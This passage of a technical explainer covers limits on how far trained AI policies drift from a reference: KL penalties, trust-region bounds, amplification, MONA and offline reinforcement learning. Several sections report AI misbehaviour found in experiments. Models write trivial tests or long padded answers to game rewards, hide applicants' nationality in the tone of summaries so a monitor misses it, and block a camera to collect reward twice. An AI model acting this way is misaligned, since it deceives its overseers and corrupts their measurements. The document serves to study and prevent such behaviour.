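The last column shows how well the model learned the narrow, unpleasant behaviour its training data taught. A KL coefficient of 0.03 halved general misalignment without hindering this narrow learning. A coefficient of 0.1 removed about 92% of the general misalignment, but also about 31% of the narrow learning. Across all four datasets, a coefficient of 0.1 cut general misalignment by at least 90%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

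They then used the same coefficient on harmless tasks. One was arithmetic with the symbols swapped, so that in one version "4 + 2" means 4 times 2. Another was answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. For school mathematics they used reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | Coefficient of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
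| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Arithmetic with swapped symbols (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The KL penalty completely blocked the swapped arithmetic and did no harm in Faroese. In school mathematics, raising the coefficient to 0.3 reduced accuracy to 78.3%, and raising it to 1.0 reduced accuracy to 61.3%, lower than before training. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that the penalty obstructs tasks that need behaviour very different from the original model's, but they leave open how often real tasks need such behaviour.

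Their formula doesn't fully explain the failure on swapped arithmetic. If the original model gives the newly correct digit a probability of one in a million, learning it completely would lower the ordinary training loss by 13.8 and increase the penalty by only about 1.4. The best policy under that objective should therefore learn the new rules. The model may have failed because it was trained for only one pass through the data, or because of how the software scaled the penalty.

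A different defence did better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary, well-behaved examples, choosing ones to which a misaligned model would assign especially low probability. This reduced general misalignment by 94% on average and left the harmless tasks almost unaffected. But it doesn't limit how far the model can move in situations the extra examples don't cover.

### Other experiments that vary the penalty

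Few other studies vary the penalty while measuring both misbehaviour and useful learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes close, using a flawed reward model to train a small model to summarize posts. A larger KL coefficient kept the policy closer to the reference but also restricted exploration. A method that suppresses updates only where the reward model seems unreliable did best, reaching a higher peak score on a stand-in for the true reward at a moderate KL divergence.

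*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines models whose only reward is a measure of their own certainty. These models tend to become more and more certain and then collapse. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 slowed this moderately.

A KL penalty may also fail to stop a narrow harm that the training data teaches directly. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models hidden biases for others to study. Across three biases, 9 of 24 attempts succeeded with a KL coefficient of 0.1, compared with 5 of 24 without the penalty. These numbers are too small to show that the penalty helped instill the biases, but it didn't prevent them. It also didn't measurably preserve the models' other abilities.

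### Why a coefficient is not a guarantee

A KL coefficient sets a price for moving away from the reference, while a KL budget sets a limit. The price implies a limit only if training leaves the policy with at least as high an objective value as the reference had. In that case the penalty can't exceed the gain in reward, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \frac{\text{gain in reward}}{\lambda}.$$

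If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL coefficient of 0.001 lets the trained policy diverge from the reference policy by up to 1,000 nats. Only 13.8 nats are needed to make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. A coefficient of 0.1 allows up to 10 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of the same disaster to about 76%. The limit also starts over each time the reference policy is replaced. The penalty may help stabilize training, but at the coefficients in current use it gives almost no assurance about rare harms.

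Benchmarks can't supply the missing assurance. Pass@k counts only correct answers, not other behavior. Tests for misalignment can detect harm directly, but they can miss harm too rare to appear in the sample. If a model gave 2,400 acceptable answers in a row, its true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as about one in 800 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would give about 1,250 misaligned answers daily.

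## Moving the reference policy through trust regions and amplification

A limit on departure from a reference policy resets whenever the developers replace the reference. They can take a small permitted step, make the improved policy the new reference, and repeat the process indefinitely. Each step raises the cap on benefit, but also the harm the policy could do relative to the original. A performance floor can hold through all the steps, provided the developers measure the true return again each time.

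### Conservative policy iteration

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how good each action is and then switch to the best-looking action in every state. If the estimates are wrong, the switch can make the policy much worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the estimated values can lower the return by up to 198 times the size of the error.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more cautious method, *conservative policy iteration*. The new policy mostly follows the old one, and follows the greedy policy $\pi'$ with a small probability $\alpha$ at each decision:

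$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

The right $\alpha$ depends on the *advantage* of the greedy actions. An action's advantage is the extra return the system can expect from taking it once and then going back to the old policy. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. Kakade and Langford prove that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the return is measured as an average reward per step, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4R)$ raises the return by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/(8R)$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the new policy follows the greedy one in one decision out of 4,000, and the return is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.00125.

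The step is so small because the old policy's data can only be used to estimate the value of single departures from it. After one greedy action, the system may be in an unfamiliar state where further greedy actions could go badly. Such a loss requires two departures, so it shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^2$, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$. If $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ always gives a net improvement.

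Before each update, the algorithm runs the current policy to get a new estimate of $\mathbb{A}$, and it stops when the estimate is too small to rely on. If $R = 1$ and the greedy step always comes within 0.1 of the best possible $\mathbb{A}$, the algorithm stops within 7,200 rounds. With high probability, every update improves the policy, so the last policy is better than the first even if the two behave very differently.

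Moving the reference policy removes the fixed cap on what the policy may do, but the system still has to find the good behaviour. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states with a reward at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the reward. A policy that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to get there, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. They therefore let the algorithm start from a broad range of states. Their limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one is proportional to a coverage ratio, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the algorithm starts there. The guaranteed improvements are in the average return from those chosen starting states, so the return from the system's usual starting state might not rise at every update.

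### TRPO and its constant

After many rounds, conservative policy iteration produces a mixture of many policies, which is awkward to store and run. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any new policy, which led to their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the current one for its data to be a reliable guide. Write $\pi_k$ for the current policy and $\pi$ for the new one. Their bound is

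$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; L_k(\pi) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|s)\big).$$

- $\eta(\pi)$ is the new policy's real return and $\gamma$ the discount factor, as before.
- $L_k(\pi)$ is the *surrogate estimate* of that return. It equals the current return plus the advantages of the new policy's actions, added up over the states that the *current* policy visits.
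- $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state under the current policy.
- The maximum picks out the state $s$ where the two policies differ most.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is $4 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 = 39{,}600$, so each nat of KL divergence could reduce return by $39{,}600\,\varepsilon$.

Schulman and colleagues set the KL limit to 0.01 nats in all their experiments. At that limit, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem allows the return to fall $396\,\varepsilon$ short of the estimate. But no policy can lose more than $100\,\varepsilon$ compared with the current one, because each decision loses at most $\varepsilon$ and the discount weights add up to 100. The theorem therefore gives no protection at the step size they used.

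Pinsker's inequality shows how small a step would have to be. A change of $K$ nats in every state can raise the surrogate estimate by at most about $141\,\varepsilon\sqrt{K}$, while the theorem subtracts $39{,}600\,\varepsilon K$. The estimated gain can exceed the subtraction only if $K$ is below about 0.000013 nats, nearly 800 times smaller than 0.01. (Schulman and colleagues used a slightly loose form of Pinsker's inequality. The tight form halves the constant, which still leaves 0.01 nats about 200 times too large.)

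*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) acknowledges that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". TRPO instead limits the KL divergence, using its average over states rather than its maximum. The theory also assumes exact advantages, while the algorithm estimates them from samples. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) and *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* give a worst-case bound for the version with average KL, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average KL of 0.01 nats, this bound also exceeds the largest possible loss.

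The case for TRPO's step size is therefore mainly experimental. TRPO learned to control simulated robots that swim, hop and walk, while a version with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. Limiting the maximum KL was practical only on a pole-balancing task, where this stricter limit only slowed learning somewhat.

### What PPO keeps

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduces PPO, which uses density ratios instead of a KL limit. PPO clips the ratio between the new and current policies to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that pushing a ratio beyond the range doesn't improve the objective further. Updates aimed at other actions can still move the ratio outside the range. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipping doesn't define a formal trust region and that the policy can end up arbitrarily far outside the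 range. PPO does have an improvement guarantee from a different theory, mirror learning.

Researchers still build methods for language models on TRPO's bound. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a version that uses total variation distance. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to training with verifiable rewards, where it holds for the KL divergence in either direction. But the method replaces the maximum over prompts with the average over a batch, which can hide a large change on one prompt. If 1,000 prompts have an average KL of 0.01 nats, one prompt could have a KL of 10 nats while the rest have zero, and 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million disaster likely on that prompt.

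### How small steps add up

Suppose a policy's behaviour on each task is a single number, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the original policy, and larger numbers are better. Moving the mean by $d$ without changing the spread produces a KL divergence of $d^2/2$. A limit of 0.02 nats therefore allows a shift of 0.2. Suppose also that any number above 4.75 is a disaster, which has a probability of about one in a million at the start. Here is what happens when every step goes in the same direction:

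| Steps | Shift in the mean | Sum of the steps' KL (nats) | KL from the original policy (nats) | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.6 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 60% |

Ten steps bring ten times the improvement of one step, but a hundred times the KL divergence from the original policy. The total divergence can far exceed the sum of the steps because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Someone who compares only consecutive policies would see 0.02 nats at every step, including the one where disaster becomes likely.

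Limits on the density ratio multiply across steps. If no step makes any action more than $t$ times as likely, $k$ steps can make it up to $t^k$ times as likely, so both the harm bound and the benefit cap grow from $t$ to $t^k$. Even if PPO's ratios never went above 1.2, 38 updates could make an action 1,000 times as likely, and 76 could make it a million times as likely.

If the ranking of actions never changes, moving the reference policy achieves only what a looser limit could have achieved at the start. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ that takes another such quantilizer as its reference keeps the top quarter of the original policy's behaviour. Ten in succession keep about the top thousandth, as would one quantilizer with $q \approx 0.001$. Repeated rounds of KL-regularized training, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26, would likewise be equivalent to one round with a smaller KL coefficient if each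 round reached its optimum. The practical advantage of small steps is that developers can stop and inspect the policy between them.

### Measuring the true return again

The coding assistant shows what can go wrong if they look only at the proxy. Suppose the designers train it on the proxy reward with $\lambda = 1$, make the result the new reference, and repeat:

| Round | Proxy return | True return |
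| --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.96 | −0.30 |

Every round improves the proxy return, as the theory guarantees. The true return peaks in the third round, and by the eighth it is below its starting value. Designers would have no reason to stop at the third round unless they measured the true return after every round.

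Conservative policy iteration avoids this only if the reward it measures is the true one. Its guarantee, like TRPO's, applies to whatever reward the algorithm receives. In RLHF, running the new policy again and scoring its responses with the same reward model gives new data but doesn't check the reward model itself. Checking it would take new human comparisons of the new policy's responses.

Even true measurements can contain errors, and the chances of error add up over repeated tests. If each test wrongly approves a harmful update 1% of the time, the chance of at least one bad approval in 50 tests can be as high as 50%. Kakade and Langford make each estimate accurate enough to keep the total chance of failure over all rounds below a chosen level. A floor on the average return also doesn't rule out harms too rare to appear in the sample.

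### Updated references in preference training

Language-model developers have begun to move the reference on purpose, as NVIDIA did with the resets in ProRL. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried this with DPO and two similar methods, IPO and KTO, all of which train on a fixed set of preferences. They either moved the reference's parameters part of the way toward the current model's at every step (a soft update) or replaced the reference with the current model at regular intervals (a hard update).

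These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against another model's. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates every 32 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The gains for DPO and IPO are large. But Gorbatovski and colleagues copied another team's set-up and took the fixed-reference scores from that team's work, so small differences in training could explain some of the gap. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by GPT-4, the gains were smaller, about 2 to 5 percentage points.

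They also measured how far the models moved. GPT-4 rated a smaller model's answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities like coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. With a fixed reference, the ratings rose and then fell as the KL from the original model grew, much as Gao and colleagues found for reward models. With a moving reference, the ratings peaked higher and at a larger KL. These models also scored better at the same large KL, so the benefit didn't come from distance alone. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that DPO with a fixed reference tends to lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, which pushes probability onto text unlike anything in the data, and resetting the reference may interrupt this.

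Updating the reference policy too often hurt performance. In summarizing Reddit posts, a small model whose reference was updated every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO in 47.4% of comparisons and lost 42.0%. With updates every 64 steps, it won 30.4% and lost 59.6%. Yet an interval of 32 steps worked well for Llama 3, so the right interval has to be found by experiment. All these scores come from GPT-4, which is a proxy for human judgment.

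He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, examine a conflict inside standard RLHF. PPO's clipping holds each update near the current policy, while the KL penalty holds it near the original one. As training moves the current policy away from the original, fewer policies are close to both. He and colleagues replace the two restrictions with one penalty:

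$$\beta\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi_k$ is the current one, $\beta$ is the total penalty per nat of divergence, and $\alpha$ is the share of that penalty applied to divergence from the original. The combined penalty is equivalent to penalizing divergence from a single blended reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_k^{1-\alpha}$.

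Judged by another language model, standard PPO's answers to requests for help beat the original model's answers 80.9% of the time. PPO with the combined penalty won 88.4% of the time, or 90.4% with clipping as well. He and colleagues then built a simpler method, DAR, in which the model imitates its own sampled responses and gives more weight to the better ones. Averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the original model, against 85.2% for GRPO, the best of the other methods. Nearly all of that lead came from summarization and helpfulness; on harmlessness, DAR won 85.8% and GRPO 85.5%.

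The combined penalty still caps the benefit as long as $\alpha$ is above zero. Suppose the reward $r$ stays fixed and every round reaches its optimum. After each round the policy is then proportional to $\pi_0 e^{s r}$ for some number $s$, and the next round changes $s$ to $(1-\alpha)s + 1/\beta$. This settles at

$$s = \frac{1}{\alpha\beta},$$

which is exactly the policy that a penalty of $\alpha\beta$ toward the original model alone would give. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, two values from He and colleagues' experiments, the long-run price is only 0.005 per nat. Their method therefore allows a larger total departure while keeping each step modest, and some of its advantage over PPO may come from this looser anchor. Their comparison of reward against KL doesn't settle the matter for DAR, because it plots DAR's blended divergence, part of which measures distance from the current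 policy.

At $\alpha = 0$ there is no anchor, and $s$ grows without limit. When He and colleagues tried this, the reward went up, but the model began to exploit the reward model by writing needlessly long responses, and in 8% of cases it failed to end its response properly.

### Improving the reference with copies of itself

Trust-region methods improve the reference policy by optimizing a reward. *Amplification* improves it by giving a trusted person help, such as extra time, tools or AI assistants. Developers then train a model to imitate the assisted person, and that model becomes a better assistant for the next round.

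*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of amplification for answering questions. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The model learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so the person can't rely on it, and it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

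A model trained this way can be very far from the unaided person even when it is very close to its latest reference. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million chance of correctly comparing two designs for a city's transit system in an afternoon. A density-ratio limit of 100 relative to that person would limit the model's chance of success to at most one in 10,000. With a team of assistants to estimate costs, forecast demand and look for risks, the person might succeed half the time. A model that perfectly imitated the whole team would do the same.

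Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network or applying a permutation up to 64 times. A short program stood in for the person. To apply a permutation 32 times, for example, the program asked the model to apply it 16 times, then asked for another 16 starting from the result. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. People already know how to split up these problems, so the results don't show whether they can do the same with economic policy or scientific research.

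The argument that amplification is safe works by induction. Its assumptions are that the person is trustworthy, that a trustworthy person with trustworthy assistants is still trustworthy, and that imitation preserves trustworthiness. Then the first model is trustworthy, so the person assisted by copies of it is too, and so is the next model, for any number of rounds. If every assumption held exactly, amplification would not impose a fixed cap on the benefits, and the risk would not grow.

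In practice imitation is imperfect, and errors from each round carry into the next. Christiano and colleagues found that the model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team did slightly worse on problems one level deeper than the model did on the level below, because it needed several correct answers at once. A loss of accuracy is tolerable, but sabotage compounds in the same way. Suppose the person consults ten copies per question, one corrupted answer is enough to corrupt the result, and each round of imitation corrupts another one in a million answers. The corruption rate then grows about tenfold every round, and after six rounds about one answer in ten is corrupt.

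Checking can stop this growth. If the person catches 95% of the corrupted answers, ten copies pass on an average of only half a corrupted answer for each one in the previous round, and the rate levels off at about two in a million. The errors grow only when the number of copies times the share of errors missed is greater than 1. Some of Christiano and colleagues' programs included such checks. The shortest-path program tested whether a suggested next step was connected to the starting point, and it returned a question mark when the answers were inconsistent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a stronger arrangement, in which the person and the assistants also inspect the new model whenever the target of imitation changes. All such checks depend on the copies not sharing an error that the person can't recognize.

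Game-playing systems like AlphaZero use a similar loop. Search improves the current player, and a network learns to imitate the improved player. The rules of the game determine who won, so every round measures the true return. But amplification is meant for questions without such an outside measure, so a slow drift in the model's standards could go unnoticed.

### Limiting plans to what an overseer can judge

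Developers can also limit a system by what a person is able to judge in advance, without tying it to anyone's actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system's early actions set up a later one that earns undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages any early action that leads to a high reward later, whether or not anybody understands why it works. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) ignores later rewards. In each state $s$ the system picks the action $a$ that maximizes

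$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this judgment without seeing how the plan turns out. The system can then learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second task easy. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the tests with the reward for the code. It scored lower on the measured reward and higher on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had prompted the model to begin as a bad programmer, so that training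 had something to improve.)

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, and then decided accordingly. The monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

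In the last experiment, a system in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Systems that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. The fully myopic system pushed in one box, as intended, but it needed fairly accurate approval. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the system had to plan further ahead to succeed.

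Approval must not depend on real outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a second, frozen model that read the summaries. The trained model quickly learned to influence the frozen model through its tone, and the hacking returned.

MONA can do better than its overseer. If the approval equals the return that an expert would get by taking over after the action, MONA's policy gets at least as much measured reward as the expert from every state. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, whereas imitation gives none. Developers could repeat the step by basing the approval on the improved policy's own return each time, but this would be ordinary policy iteration. It would eventually find the multi-step hacks as well, because MONA's protection depends on keeping the overseer's judgment as the standard.

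Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will almost always get less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, and they don't recommend it for current systems. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that hard-codes the expected answers or the coding assistant's edit to a failing test. It removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that none occur, since a system can carry out the first half of one by accident.

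The benefit cap now depends on what the overseer can recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA. A better judge, such as a research team or a prediction market, would raise the cap, but the overseer would then have to trust that judge. Traders betting on the loan system's reward might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. Their forecast would then reward the behaviour the overseer wanted to prevent.

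## Offline reinforcement learning and the limit set by the data

Trust-region methods require running each new policy to measure its return, which often can't be done safely. A hospital, for example, can't try half-trained treatment policies on patients, and no patient simulator is accurate enough to use instead. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records, such as the hospital's own. Its reference policy is the one that produced those records, called the *data policy* here.

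The amount of data then limits how far a system can safely depart from the data policy, from a long way where records are plentiful to not at all where there are none.

### Why untested actions look good

Suppose the best of eleven actions always earns 0.5. The other ten each earn 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The dataset has hundreds of records of the best action and one record of each of the others. The chance that at least one of those ten tries earned 1 is 94%. A system that picks the action with the highest average recorded reward will then choose a lucky action, whose expected reward is half that of the best action.

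Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They prove that for any dataset of at least 500 records, this kind of failure can cause a large loss even when the data policy takes the best action more than 90% of the time.

In tasks with many steps, the error spreads. The usual methods estimate a *Q-value* for each state and action, which is the return from taking that action in that state and then following the current policy. They compute it from the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If the policy favours an overrated action in the next state, the estimates also rise for every action that leads there. An online system would soon try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but an offline system cannot try it.

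### Staying close or being pessimistic

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common remedies. Designers can keep the new policy close to the data policy or lower the estimated values of actions that the data supports poorly.

Lowering the estimates is a form of pessimism. In the simplest version, the system picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

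where $\hat r(a)$ is the action's average recorded reward, $N(a)$ is the number of times it appears in the data and $k$ is the number of actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, every true average lies within $b(a)$ of its estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 99% of patients and treatment B to 1%. A worked for 50% of its patients and B for 70%. With $\delta$ = 5%, the low estimates are:

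| Patients in the data | Patients given B | Low estimate for A | Low estimate for B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.23 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.55 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 | B |

A density-ratio limit of 2 would cap B at 2% of patients in all three rows, and the average success rate would be 50.4%. The pessimistic rule gives B to everyone once about 44 patients have received it, which raises the success rate to 70%. That policy has a density ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats relative to the reference policy.

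According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value might be high. With only 1,000 patients in the data, the hospital therefore keeps giving the worse treatment.

### How CQL works

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely used method called CQL. It repeats three steps:

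1. For each record, compute a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the current policy.
2. Fit the Q-values to these targets, while pushing down the Q-values of actions the current policy favours and pushing up those of actions in the data.
3. Shift the policy toward actions with higher Q-values.

In the second step, CQL chooses $Q$ to minimize

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\left[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\right],$$

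averaged over the states in the data. Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ is the data policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the system can store a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

CQL adjusts each action's estimated value according to its density ratio. The estimate falls by $2\alpha$ for an action that the new policy takes three times as often as the data policy, and rises by $\alpha$ for an action that the data policy takes but the new policy never does.

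Averaging the charge over the new policy's actions gives $\alpha$ times

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

which is the *chi-squared divergence* from the data policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. They also prove that CQL finds the policy with the highest estimated return minus a penalty proportional to this divergence.

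CQL is usually classed as a pessimistic method, but by this result it is also a similarity penalty. For a fixed $\alpha$, the penalty for always choosing treatment B is $99\alpha$ whether 10 patients or 10,000 have received it. At $\alpha = 0.01$ CQL would give B to 11% of patients, and at $\alpha = 0.001$ to all of them. More data therefore raises the cap on benefits only if the designers also lower $\alpha$. The theory allows this, because the $\alpha$ needed to prevent overestimates shrinks as the data grows.

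CQL also has a lower bound on its performance relative to the data policy. The possible loss from sampling error grows with the square root of the new policy's average density ratio and shrinks with the square root of the number of records per state. The estimated gain in return offsets this possible loss.

### The best policy that the data covers

The basic guarantee for pessimism takes only one line to prove. Let $\hat a$ be the action that the pessimistic rule picks and $a$ any other action. If every estimate is within its margin $b$, then

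$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

The first and last steps hold because the estimates are accurate to within $b$, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest low estimate. The loss compared with $a$ is at most $2b(a)$. This bound depends on how well the data covers $a$, and adding a thousand untested alternatives would barely change it.

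For a comparison policy $\pi$ with many steps, the coverage coefficient is again the largest density ratio, now taken over states and actions instead of whole responses:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the records. The typical result for a pessimistic method with $n$ records is

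$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; K\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi}{n}},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $K$ depends on the length and complexity of the task. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove results of this form and show that, unless the data is close to an expert's, no method can do much better. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that the loss from missing coverage is impossible to eliminate.

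The guarantee doesn't limit this ratio, but a comparison policy with a coefficient of 100 needs about 100 times as many records as one with a coefficient of 1. The ceiling is therefore roughly the best policy whose coefficient is small compared with $n$, and that policy may be far better than the average behaviour in the data.

Without pessimism, the data must cover every policy the system might choose, since it could choose any policy whose value it overestimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) surveys both kinds of guarantee, along with ways to lower the coefficient by making assumptions about how values vary. Suppose half the patients in a dataset received one pill, half received two, and nobody received three. The coefficient for always giving three pills is infinite. If the benefit is known to be a straight-line function of the dose, the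 relevant coefficient is only 10, because the two observed doses determine the line. But if three pills are a poisonous dose, the straight-line assumption is wrong and the guarantee fails.

### Joining two mediocre trips

A delivery robot drives from a depot to a junction and then to a customer. On each leg it can take a fast road, worth 5 points, or a slow road, worth 1.

| How often in the data | First leg | Second leg | Total |
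| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the trips | Fast | Slow | 6 |
| Half of the trips | Slow | Fast | 6 |
| Never | Fast | Fast | 10 |

An offline method works backward from the junction, where the fast road is worth 5. At the depot, the fast road is therefore worth 5 + 5 = 10 and the slow road 1 + 5 = 6. The system takes the fast road twice and earns 10, although no recorded trip earned more than 6. The coverage coefficient of this policy is only 2, because each fast leg appears in half of the trips.

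A method that treats each trip as a single choice can't do this. The joined trip has an infinite density ratio, so the best trip available to the method earns 6. Jiang and Xie describe the same contrast in a task with one state, where the data policy picks between two actions at random. Over 40 steps, a policy that always takes the same action has a density ratio of about a trillion if the whole sequence is treated as a single choice, but its coverage coefficient is 2.

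In 2020, Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of joining with a simulated four-legged robot that had to combine pieces of recorded routes to get through mazes. In two versions of a medium-sized maze, a policy that imitated the data scored 0 out of 100, while CQL scored 61 and 54. In the large maze, CQL scored only about 15.

Joining assumes that the junction is the same however the robot got there. If the fast first leg drains the battery so that the fast second leg strands the robot, the state has to include the battery level, and the data then no longer cover the joined trip. If the state omits the battery level, the system predicts with high confidence that the failing trip will earn 10 points. For the same reason, joining can turn harmless steps into a harmful plan, as in the earlier example of the 40-bit password, and a bound on harm over whole sequences no longer applies.

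### When offline learning beats imitation

Designers could ignore the rewards and train a system to copy the recorded actions, which is called *behavioural cloning*. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared this with offline reinforcement learning in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* They found that if the data comes from a perfect expert and the designers know nothing else about the task, no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case.

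Offline learning can outperform cloning when only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to the door, but it has to steer carefully through the doorway. Offline learning can use rewards to find out which choices along the way don't matter, whereas cloning tries to reproduce them all. Offline learning also has an advantage when the system starts from different places than the expert did, or when the data includes mistakes.

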